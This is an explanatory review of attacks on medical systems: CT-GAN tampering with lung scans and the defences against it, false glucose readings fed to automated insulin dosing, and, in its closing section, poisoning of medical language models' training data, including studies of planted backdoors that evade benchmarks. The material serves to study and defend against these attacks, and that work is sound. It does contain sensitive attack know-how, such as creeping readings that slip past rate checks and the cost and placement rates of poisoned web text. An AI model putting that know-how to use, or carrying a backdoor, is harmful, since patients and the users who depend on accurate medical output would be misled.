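A technician runs the scanner from a nearby computer, which sends each scan to the hospital's image archive (picture archiving and communication system, or PACS). Scanners, archives and viewing programs share a file format called DICOM. If the hospital has detection software, the software typically copies the scan from the archive, marks suspicious spots and sends back its results. A radiologist then opens the images on a workstation and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan.

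In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) examined where on this route an attacker could alter a scan. An attacker who controls the scanner's computer, the archive or the link between them can change every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can change only the scans opened there. By then the detection software may already have processed the original, and its marks could contradict the picture on the radiologist's screen, so an attacker who wants the two to agree has to alter the scan before the software processes it.

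The team tried this in a working hospital, with its permission. They connected a small computer to the link beside a CT scanner and scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images twice, once unencrypted to an internal viewing service and once to the archive over a connection that should have been encrypted, and the team could read both. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members. This was a single hospital some years ago, but the test shows that an attacker may need only brief physical access.

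### Changes that fool only the software

In an evasion attack on a detection program, the attacker alters the scan too faintly for a radiologist to notice. The attacker does not have to allow for changes in lighting or position, as is also the case when an image is altered between an aircraft's camera and its network. Many medical models also share a few standard designs, so one attack may work on several products. The review *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* makes both points, drawing on earlier work by Finlayson and colleagues.

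*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) collects results from several experiments. On lung scans, an attack that used the model's weights reduced accuracy by 36%, while one that changed a single pixel without using the weights reduced it by 2 to 3%. On mammograms, another attack reduced accuracy by up to 30%, but the altered images scored below 0.2 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical. A radiologist would probably have noticed a change that large, so the loss of accuracy means little unless the size of the change is also known.

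A radiologist who reads the whole scan independently is a good defence against faint changes. The radiologist can dismiss a false mark on healthy lung tissue after a second look, and can still see a tumour that the software missed. The protection is weaker if the hospital uses the software to decide which scans to read first, because a scan wrongly marked as clear may wait for days. It is weaker still if radiologists have learned to look mainly at the areas the software marks.

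### Adding and removing tumours

Mirsky and colleagues wanted to fool the radiologist as well. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the fakes become more convincing. The team trained one GAN to add lung tumours and another to remove them, using a public collection of 888 scans. Their program replaces a small block of the scan with generated tissue that blends into its surroundings, and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. It works in milliseconds without human help, so malicious software could alter a scan on its way to the archive.

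Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. The team also tested a cancer detector that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. The table shows how many patients each radiologist and the detector misdiagnosed.

| Scans | Radiologists' wrong diagnoses | Software's wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 healthy, unaltered | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
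| 10 with cancer, unaltered | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The paper's summary gives higher rates for removals. It states that the radiologists declared 94% of those patients healthy and that the software misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered. Both sets of figures show that the attack nearly always worked.

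Based on the results on unaltered scans, a hospital would have had good reason to trust this arrangement. When cancers were removed from the scans, the radiologists and the program each missed about nine in ten of them for the same reason, which is a common-mode failure.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. Added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time and removed ones 87%, according to the paper's summary, but its main text gives 70% and 90%. These figures are rough. With three readers and five scans of each kind, 60% is 9 of 15 readings, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The software has no comparable figure because a fixed program can't be warned in the same way.

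Even after the warning, the radiologists identified only 2 of the 30 places where the program had removed a tumour. They also wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 unaltered places. Removals are hard to spot because they leave ordinary-looking tissue.

Radiologists can catch crude forgeries. In a separate test, the team pasted real tumours from other patients into ten scans and mixed these with ten genuine cancer scans. One radiologist identified all ten forgeries but also called three of the genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, and their grain did not match the surrounding image.

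Adding a fake tumour to a scan can seriously harm the patient. The radiologists judged that a third of the patients with fake tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. But doctors usually take new images before operating or to guide a biopsy needle, and the attacker would have to alter those too. If the attacker instead removes a real tumour from the scan, doctors order no further tests, and the cancer grows until it causes symptoms or appears on a later scan. Removal therefore seems more dangerous as well as harder to detect.

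### Who would alter a scan

The best-known argument about why someone would alter a scan concerns insurance payments. Finlayson and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that American insurers often require a particular test as proof of a diagnosis before they pay. If software reads the test, a clinic could alter the image to get the result it needs for payment. The clinic would need access only to the image it submits, not to the model. Finlayson and colleagues say that "upcoding", in which a clinic looks for combinations of billing codes that pay more, is arguably already an attack of this kind on the insurer's payment software. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* also cites their point that manipulation is hard to prove when experts disagree about the right reading.

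A sceptic can object that anyone able to alter a medical record has easier ways to cheat. A dishonest clinic can submit another patient's scan, exaggerate symptoms in its notes or bill for a test it never performed. This is the same objection as the one about knocking over a stop sign. It was probably right about most billing fraud in 2018, when altering an image convincingly took technical skill.

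The objection is weaker if the insurer examines the image itself, because false notes are then not enough and the insurer can recognise a scan that a clinic has already used for another claim. It is also weaker for people who cannot edit the hospital's notes or issue a false bill, such as patients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, warn that a patient could turn their own normal chest X-ray into one that shows a disease and use it to claim insurance or disability benefits.

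An intruder who wants to harm a particular patient could rewrite the radiologist's report, which is simpler than forging a scan, but a second doctor who opened the scan would see that the report was wrong. An altered scan leads an honest radiologist to sign a false finding, and anyone who checks the file later is likely to reach the same conclusion. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest political motives, such as frightening a candidate into withdrawing from an election. No such attack on a real patient appears to be known.

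### Fakes from ordinary image editors

In 2019 an attacker needed a collection of suitable scans and more than a day of training for each GAN. Attackers no longer need either for flat images, because general-purpose image editors can alter them from written instructions. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten such editors, including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image, to add disease to 30,000 healthy images and remove it from 30,000 others. The images were chest X-rays, brain MRI pictures and retinal photographs. A full CT scan is harder to edit this way because its hundreds of slices must be consistent with one another.

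Radiologists often fail to recognise fake scans. Tordjman and colleagues (2026) showed 17 radiologists X-rays, half of them made with ChatGPT, and asked about image quality and diagnosis. Only seven noticed that some of the images were artificial. Once the radiologists knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Experience made no difference, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

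Wang and colleagues compared generating whole X-rays from scratch with editing real ones, which is closer to what an attacker in a hospital would do. They gave two current image models the findings from real radiology reports, with or without a normal X-ray to start from, and asked four radiologists to judge 1,280 artificial and 320 real images. The radiologists recognised 56% of the images made from text alone as artificial, but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real images artificial.

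That false-alarm rate would make visual checks useless in a hospital. If 100 of 100,000 X-rays were edited fakes, a radiologist with these detection rates would recognise 34 of them and wrongly flag about 7,600 genuine ones. Radiologists may do even worse in practice, since four fifths of the study's images were artificial and the readers knew they were looking for fakes.

There is less evidence on removals. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), 16 radiologists rated the realism of healthy-looking brain images, some real and some generated, and scored the real ones only slightly higher. The study did not simulate an attack, but its result is consistent with the 2019 finding that generated healthy tissue looks ordinary.

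### Software that looks for tampering

Programs trained to detect fakes do better than people. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested a detector on images from twelve generators across six types of scan, and the detector outperformed human experts. But an attacker can use a generator that the detector was not trained on.

*HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on lung scans altered by one generator could spot scans altered by others. The score was the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered scan a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The *HexMIL* detector averaged 92%, and the best competitor 83%. The *HexMIL* detector's score was lowest, at 84 to 86%, when it was trained on scans altered by CT-GAN.

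A detector with a score of 92% could still miss most altered scans in use. If the suspicion scores of altered and unaltered scans follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine scans would catch only about 37% of altered ones. At that threshold, a hospital that made 50,000 CT scans a year would get about 500 false alarms annually. All the test scans came from one collection, and Pontorno and colleagues note that other hospitals' scanners could change the results. They add that an earlier detector of a different design is particularly weak at detecting removals.

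Chen and colleagues trained their detector to mark the suspicious area before classifying the scan, so that a radiologist can check it. This helps with false alarms, but if an attacker has skillfully removed something from the scan, the radiologist may still find nothing wrong.

General-purpose models that handle both images and text are poor detectors. In Tordjman's study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 correctly classified 85% and 83% of the ChatGPT images and their real counterparts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro managed only 56%. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that a false source label can also mislead such models. They gave the models genuine and edited images with patient details, and changed only the line of text naming the image's source. When that line named an AI editing tool, accuracy on genuine images fell by 61.1% on average. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, went from recognising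 97.6% of genuine chest X-rays to none.

The label can also make a fake look genuine. When the label named a hospital as the source, Gemini 3 Flash's detection of edited children's X-rays fell from 19% to 12%. An attacker who can edit a scan can usually edit the text stored with it, so a written label doesn't show where an image came from. Telling the models to ignore the label hardly helped when it had changed their verdict. Chiu and colleagues had more success by replacing the label with "Unknown", checking whether the answer changed, and then relying on the image if the model was confident about it.

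### Encrypted links and signed scans

Encrypting the connection would stop the interception that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated, but it would not protect scans stored in the archive. Hospitals also have to check that the encryption works, since the connection at the hospital in the test was only nominally encrypted. The supplier of that hospital's archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers do not encrypt these connections because "it is not common practice". Some older scanners and databases cannot handle encryption, and some hospitals assume that an archive with no direct internet connection does not need it.

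A digital signature makes changes to a scan detectable wherever the scan is stored or sent. The scanner calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's viewing program recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the scanner's public key. An attacker with access to the archive can still alter the scan but cannot produce a valid signature for the new version. Any change invalidates the signature, so the check detects faint changes as well as realistic ones. The signature must also cover the patient's identity and the date, or an attacker could substitute another patient's genuine signed scan.

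Mirsky and colleagues call signatures the best way to detect tampering. In 2019 the DICOM standard already allowed them and some archive suppliers offered them, but the team had never seen a hospital use them. The idea dates back to at least 1995, when the journal *Radiology* published a paper on signing medical images that *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) cites. Tordjman, Wang and their colleagues were still recommending signatures in 2026, which suggests that little has changed.

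Nobody seems to have surveyed hospitals about their reasons for not signing scans, but several are easy to see. As with authenticated transponder replies, signatures help little until most equipment supports them. A scanner that cannot sign may stay in service for many years, so the viewing program has to accept unsigned scans, and an attacker can then delete the signature. Compressing a scan or removing a patient's name for research invalidates the signature, so each program that makes a legitimate change would need its own key. Hospitals would have to issue and renew all these keys, and ensure that an expired one never stops a doctor from viewing a stroke patient's scan at night. The expense is hard to justify when there are no known attacks.

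A hospital could avoid some of these problems by showing a warning instead of blocking the scan. It knows which of its scanners can sign, so a missing signature on a scan from one of them is suspicious. Wang and colleagues recommend hash checks and transfer logs, among other measures. Even without signatures, a hospital could store each scan's hash on a separate system and compare it with the archive every night, so an intruder would have to break into both systems to alter an archived scan unnoticed.

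A signature shows only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. An attacker who controls the scanner's computer can alter the image before the computer signs it. An X-ray that a claimant emails to an insurer as an ordinary picture has no signature, so the insurer would have to ask the hospital for the signed original to check it.

RSNA also recommends invisible watermarks as a safeguard, but unlike signatures, they slightly change the image. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* treats such a change as an attack in itself, because it can mislead diagnostic software.

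### Comparison with earlier scans

Radiologists already compare new scans with old ones, and this may be the most useful check available without new equipment. The tumours in the CT-GAN experiment averaged 14.4 mm across. Growing from 3 mm to that size takes nearly seven doublings in volume, or almost two years at 100 days per doubling, which is fairly fast for lung cancer. A tumour of that size would therefore be surprising if last year's scan was clear. Infections can appear more quickly, but doctors usually respond to an unexplained spot with another scan, which would also expose a fake. A removed tumour is even easier to notice if it appears on last year's scan but not on this year's.

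Wang and colleagues' study offers some indirect support. When radiologists were shown an edited X-ray they had previously missed, alongside a real one showing the same disease, they identified the fake in 79 to 84% of cases. They had to choose one of the two, so guessing would have scored 50%. The experiment shows that comparison helps people notice oddities in an image, but the real X-ray came from a different patient, so it did not test comparison with the patient's own history.

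Many patients have no earlier scan to compare with a suspect one. When there is an earlier scan, it is usually in the same archive as the new one, and an attacker who controls the archive can alter both. Mirsky and colleagues found that an attacker could simulate a tumour's growth from one scan to the next. A copy held by another hospital, or on a disc the patient took home, is much harder for the attacker to reach.

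## False sensor readings and automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin pump can act on a false glucose reading within minutes, and a dose cannot be taken back once delivered. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose (sugar) from the blood. Too much injected insulin can kill within hours, and too little can kill within days.

### From the sensor to the pump

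A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor, usually worn on the arm or abdomen, that measures glucose in the fluid around the cells. About every five minutes, it sends a reading by radio to a phone or directly to the pump. A program called the controller estimates where the patient's glucose is heading and how much earlier insulin is still active, since insulin can keep working for up to six hours. It then calculates a dose and signals the pump to deliver it. The next reading shows the result, which makes the process a loop.

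A neural network can help with the prediction, for example by recognising that the patient has begun to eat. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) noted that the fully automated systems then on the market did not use machine learning. Approved products that do use it, such as the insulin-dosing app d-Nav, recommend a dose that the patient can take or ignore. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental system in which a neural network sets the pump's doses automatically. One person had used it to manage his diabetes since late 2023, at first without the network.

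### Fifteen devices, examined on paper

Many diabetes apps are exposed to false data injection because they accept readings from sensors made by other companies. An app's maker may not know which sensors its customers use or how secure those sensors are.

Mitra and colleagues built tools to help manufacturers find such weaknesses before a product goes on sale. Their systems-theoretic method treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. An analyst draws a diagram of the parts that exchange data or commands, such as the glucose meter, phone, model, pump and patient. Questionnaires record which radio links, operating systems and other technology each part uses. Software then searches public databases for known weaknesses, recalls and injury reports, and a language model turns the results into possible attack steps.

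The team also summarised a manual review of 15 approved devices that use machine learning, including five for diabetes. The reviewers judged that attackers could feed false data to 11 of the devices through connected equipment, with consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They looked for a published attack on each device's learning method and a known weakness in the equipment or links around it, but did not attack the devices themselves.

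The figure of 11 is therefore a count of leads to check. Manufacturers seldom publish their methods, so the learning method is a guess for about half of the devices. An earlier review by largely the same group listed a recurrent neural network for d-Nav, while the 2025 review listed reinforcement learning. The attack cited against d-Nav's method comes from a study of charging in electricity grids. The evidence about connected equipment is firmer, because a weakness in a router or phone does not depend on the model.

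For its case study, the team had the language model plan an attack on d-Nav. In the nine-step plan, the attacker enters the patient's home network through an unpatched router and replaces the glucose readings on their way to d-Nav's model, causing it to recommend too much insulin. The patient or a pump then delivers the dose. The plan is plausible in outline, but the attacker alters the readings one step before calculating the false value. The tool also does not account for any safeguards the device already has, and it relies on an analyst to remove attacks that would fail.

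The researchers tried their search tool for weaknesses on five approved devices, and it found relevant published attacks for four. The study did not test a way of detecting attacks in progress.

### Fooling a glucose predictor

In the group's earlier paper, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues did run an attack, though on recorded data. They used records from six people with type 1 diabetes and a public neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They assumed the attacker could change the sensor readings on the Bluetooth link, and could see but not alter the patient's meals and insulin doses.

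The team tried to make the network predict high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low. They counted a prediction as high if it exceeded 125 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood) for a fasting patient or 180 mg/dL after a meal. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for the least and most vulnerable patients.

| True glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
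| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

These rates show little about the network's own weaknesses. The attacker could send only readings above the threshold, so an ordinary formula would also have classified glucose as high. If anything, the network was not misled by some of the false readings, probably because it also uses the patient's recent history. The experiment tested only the network's predictions and did not calculate the resulting insulin doses.

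*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, tested a defence using anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal readings look like and flag the rest before they reach the predictor. These detectors are less reliable for patients whose glucose is often high, because a falsely high reading looks normal for them. The team therefore trained its detectors on the patients whose data the simulated attack had changed least (three of the 12 in the glucose data), and added examples of attacked readings.

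With this training, one simple detector caught 27.8% more of the attacks on glucose readings than it did when trained on everybody's normal data. The share of attacks caught among the more vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71%, averaged over five detectors, four attacks and three medical datasets, two of them from hospital patients. Nearly three in ten attacked readings still went undetected, even though the simulated attacker did not know that a detector existed. An attacker who knew about it could look for false values that it accepts.

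The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. Four of the five detectors set their threshold so that about half of the training data counted as abnormal. That is reasonable when half of the training examples are attacks, but these detectors were trained only on genuine readings. They would therefore flag roughly half of all normal readings, or about 144 a day from a sensor that reports every five minutes. Flagging half of all readings at random would catch half of the attacks, so 65% is a low baseline.

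### One false reading, worked through

Patients and controllers use the same basic arithmetic to bring high glucose down:

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active.

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose a patient has a target of 120 mg/dL, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and no insulin still active. The patient's glucose is 120, so the correct dose is zero. An attacker changes the reading to 220, an unremarkable value after a meal. The controller calculates a dose of (220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2 units, which should lower the patient's glucose by 100 mg/dL, from 120 to 20.

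Blood glucose below 70 is hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, and severe cases can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. The formula becomes unreliable at such low values, because the body releases some stored glucose and the patient may feel ill and eat sugar. But the patient could be asleep, and 20 is far below any safe level.

The controller repeats the calculation every five minutes, and the last term in the formula keeps it from ordering 2 units each time. The controller instead stops at 2 units and replaces the insulin as it wears off. If the false reading lasted six hours, the pump would deliver at least another 2 units.

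Two simple safeguards reduce the harm. A dose limit caps the correction the pump may give without confirmation, at 1 unit in this example. A rate-of-change check rejects a reading that differs from the previous one by more than glucose could plausibly change in that time, here taken as 20 mg/dL in five minutes. A doctor would set both limits for each patient.

| What happens | Safeguard | Insulin given | Calculated glucose afterwards |
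|---|---|---|---|
| True glucose 120, reading jumps to 220 | None | 2 units | 20 |
| True glucose 120, reading jumps to 220 | Dose limit | 1 unit | 70 |
| True glucose 120, reading jumps to 220 | Rate check | 0 | 120 |
| True glucose 120, reading creeps up to 220 | Rate check | 2 units | 20 |
| True glucose 120, reading creeps up to 220 | Both | 1 unit | 70 |
| True glucose 220, reading correct | None | 2 units | 120 |
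| True glucose 220, reading correct | Dose limit | 1 unit | 170 |

The rate check stops a sudden jump completely, but an attacker who adds 10 mg/dL to each reading can raise it to 220 in 50 minutes without triggering the check, much as a false aircraft that moves realistically passes a collision-avoidance check. The dose limit works against both attacks because it applies however believable the reading is. It has only a modest effect on a patient who really is at 220, since the limited dose still brings them to 170, within the usual target range of 70 to 180. A patient who really is at 320 needs 4 units and would be left at 270, so the system needs a quick way to release the rest of the dose.

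The limit also has to cover a period of time. If it allowed a new unit every three hours, a long attack could still bring the patient's glucose from 70 to 20, only more slowly. Requiring a finger-stick test, which measures glucose in a drop of blood, before the second unit would stop the attack after the first, as long as the attacker cannot alter that result too.

In the 2024 experiment, a fasting prediction of 126 mg/dL counted as a successful attack. By the same arithmetic, that prediction would call for only 0.12 units of insulin for this patient, enough to lower glucose by 6 mg/dL.

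### A limit tested on a malicious model

Venugopalan and colleagues designed their dose limit for a different attacker, one who controls the neural network. Their system runs the network beside a simple formula that reacts only to current glucose and active insulin. The network can give up to three hours' worth of background insulin more than the formula would. Background insulin is the steady supply a patient needs even without eating, so for a patient who uses 0.7 units an hour, the limit is 2.1 units. If the network gives too much, the pump can deliver less background insulin afterwards while the body's own glucose production uses up the excess.

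The team tested the limit on 21 simulated patients, using a network altered to order ten times the right dose. Without the limit, time in the target range fell from 88% to zero, and the patients had low glucose the whole time. With it, they stayed in range 78% of the time. When the network worked properly, the limit lowered time in range only from about 88% to 87%. The simple formula alone kept patients in range 82% of the time.

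This is strong evidence for limiting what a learned component can do, but it does not apply to false readings. The formula and the network use the same sensor, so a falsely high value makes both calculate too large a dose of insulin, and the limit rises with the error. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor and its link are secure. A patient also needs a fixed cap, like the one in the example, to protect against false data.

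One automated insulin system checks whether glucose is responding plausibly to the insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than the insulin should cause, the pump stops delivering, and after two hours it hands control to the patient. This check would miss an attacker who holds the reading at 220 mg/dL, because glucose would appear not to fall at all. A check could look for that too, but a large meal or a blocked tube has the same effect, and in both cases the patient needs more insulin.

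Ordinary activities often trigger even the existing check. In 90 days of one user's data, it was triggered 9% of the time, though never for more than 65 minutes at a time. The team reviewed one week of the data with him and found that exercise explained every episode of half an hour or more.

### Recalls, demonstrations and known harm

*KnowSafe* (2023), a study of safety monitoring for automated insulin systems, cites 2011 reports of demonstrations in which a hacker used radio to command an insulin pump to deliver a fatal dose. Manufacturers have since recalled pumps over similar weaknesses. Mitra and colleagues found one recall in the most serious class, over remote-control accessories, that affected more than 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to change their settings.

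No attacker is known to have harmed a patient through an insulin device. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system, and no report seems to have appeared since. An attack could go unnoticed, however, because low blood sugar is a common complication of insulin treatment and a doctor would have little reason to suspect a crime. Still, an attacker usually has to be within radio range or break into the victim's phone or home network. Someone who lives with the patient and can unlock the phone may be able to order a dose without forging a reading.

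Faulty readings have done far more documented damage. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a recall affecting about 3 million glucose sensors in the United States because some gave falsely low readings. Patients who trust such a reading may skip insulin or eat sugar they do not need. The company had received reports of 736 severe events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. By 7 January, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860, according to KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate readings* (2026). These reports do not prove that the sensor caused each injury, but they do show that people act on false readings for long enough to come to harm, as an attacker would need them to.

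Software can also misread correct data. An FDA recall record describes Tandem Diabetes Care pumps that miscalculated the glucose trend around gaps in the sensor signal when glucose was above 255 mg/dL, which could lead to too much or too little insulin. An attacker can create the same kind of gap by jamming the radio link, without forging any readings.

### What the safeguards cost

Safety checks can injure patients too. Newsroom America (2026) reported that in November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that detected blockages where there were none. After each false alarm, the pump stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. Tandem had counted 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by late October. A plausibility check that stops the pump whenever a reading looks odd could fail in the same way, and an attacker could trigger it by sending absurd readings.

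The pump's response to a rejected reading matters as much as the number of readings it rejects. With a reading every five minutes, a check that wrongly rejects one in 300 would do so about once a day. If the controller ignores that reading and waits for the next, the patient is almost unaffected. If several readings in a row are rejected, the controller can return to the patient's usual background insulin rate and sound an alarm. Background insulin will not correct high glucose after a meal, but it prevents the dangerous shortage that follows when delivery stops altogether.

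Securing the radio link causes less missed treatment than other defenses. If the sensor authenticates its readings, an attacker on the link cannot alter one unnoticed, and genuine readings pass as before. The main risk is a failed connection, so patients need a backup. Links between devices can also cause harm without an attack. In 2024, a faulty phone app kept restarting and overusing Bluetooth, which drained pump batteries early, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. Authentication does not protect against a faulty sensor or a phone that the attacker already controls.

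Dose limits come next because they work whatever the cause of the error and delay only the larger corrections. A limit that is too tight would protect patients from an attack that nobody has yet reported, but it would leave some of them with high glucose every day, which damages blood vessels over the years. The faults in approved sensors and software justify a moderate limit even if no attack ever occurs.

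Low-glucose alarms depend on accurate sensor readings. Venugopalan and colleagues gave six students with diabetes an alert that predicted low glucose 15 minutes ahead, and the share of time they spent with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. If an attacker keeps the reading falsely high, that alert will not go off as the patient's glucose drops.

The patient's symptoms and a finger-stick test do not depend on the sensor. An endocrinologist interviewed in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026) tells patients to compare the reading with how they feel and to confirm a low one with a finger-stick. A sensor can lag behind the blood by up to 15 minutes, so when glucose is changing by 2 mg/dL a minute, the sensor and a finger-stick can differ by 30 mg/dL even when both are working properly. That would change the dose for the patient in the example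 by 0.6 units. A finger-stick would clearly reveal the 100 mg/dL error, provided the patient was awake to test.

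## Poisoned training data in medical language models

An attacker can poison the training data of a medical language model years before any hospital uses it, whereas one who sends false glucose readings to an insulin pump has to reach the patient's devices while the pump is in use. The same wrong advice from a poisoned model may then reach patients in many hospitals. These errors would be more scattered than an insulin overdose and harder to recognise as an attack.

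### Where hospital models get their text

During pretraining, one stage of building a language model, the model learns to continue text by training on billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of that text comes from the public web, and there is too much for anyone to read. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that 97% of the documents in one open training set come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

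Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. For a hospital, those examples may be patient records, which staff write for patient care and seldom check as training material.

Few hospitals pretrain a model themselves. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that privacy rules often push hospitals towards models that run on their own computers. Hospital developers therefore download an open model's weights from a public site such as Hugging Face and adapt them, so they rely on training done by others.

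Many systems also consult a database while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds the guidelines, articles or past reports that best match the question, and the model bases its answer on them. An attacker who can add a document to that database can influence the answers without altering the model.

### The vaccine experiment

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how little false text it takes to corrupt a model during pretraining. They used The Pile, a public training set drawn from 22 sources. They judged that an outsider could tamper with seven of these sources, including Common Crawl and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, if someone collected the set again today. Most of the medical terms were in research papers from PubMed, which the US National Library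 of Medicine regulates, but many were in Common Crawl.

Researchers used a commercial language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Every 50,000 articles cost less than $100. The team then trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the training text with false articles on general medicine, neurosurgery or medications. To reach these shares, each model probably saw every false article five to ten times, because 50,000 articles of 600 tokens make up only about 0.1% of the 31 billion training tokens.

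In a second experiment, the team poisoned a far smaller share of the training data. They replaced one million of about 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of false text about vaccines, and trained models with 4 billion weights on the result. To measure the harm, the researchers gave the models unfinished sentences about a medical term's symptoms, risks or treatment, and manually reviewed hundreds of the completions.

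With one training token in 100,000 poisoned, the model produced 4.8% more harmful content than the clean one, a modest increase but a striking one for so little poisoned data. If a clean model gave 200 harmful completions per 1,000, the poisoned one would give about 210 if the figure is a relative increase, or 248 if it means percentage points. The models were tested on completing sentences straight after pretraining, whereas a hospital would use a fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning might weaken the effect.

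### Why the exams missed it

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, fixed sets of questions used to compare models. The medical benchmarks included 1,273 questions in the style of American licensing exams. Alber and colleagues averaged each model's results over every order of the answer choices, in case a model favoured the first option.

Poisoning that affects only a few topics can go unnoticed in an exam score, which averages over all of medicine. If ten of the 1,273 questions concern vaccines and poisoning makes the model miss three more of them, its score falls by 0.24 percentage points, which is less than the test's sampling error of about 1.4 points. The exam is also multiple choice, so it does not test whether the model leaves out a warning or exaggerates a side effect when a patient asks an open question.

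Other studies also found that poisoning barely changed benchmark scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reported that GPT-4o kept similar scores after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that operate a computer. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

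### What 0.001% means in documents

The table shows how many false articles of 600 tokens each make up 0.001% of training sets of different sizes. The last column gives the share taken up by 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each, the number and length from a study discussed below.

| Training set | Articles in 0.001% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 31 billion tokens (Alber's smaller models) | about 520 | 0.0013% |
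| 105 billion tokens (Alber's larger models) | about 1,700 | 0.0004% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 4,300 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens (assumed, for a large commercial model) | 250,000 | 0.000003% |

If poisoning needs a fixed share of the data, an attacker has to plant about 150 times as many articles in the largest dataset as in Alber's. If it needs a fixed number of articles, the larger dataset offers no protection. Writing the articles is cheap either way, since 250,000 would cost less than $500 at the price Alber's team paid, but getting them into the training data is hard.

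Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try around 1.5 million pages to place 2,000 articles and nearly 190 million to place 250,000. The team simulated the comments instead of posting them. They also assumed an attacker could post on every page with comments, although moderators would delete some posts. Commercial developers may also filter more strictly.

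### A share or a number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that poisoning a model takes a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of its training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. They planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but it did not work with 100. When the team fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share, even as clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

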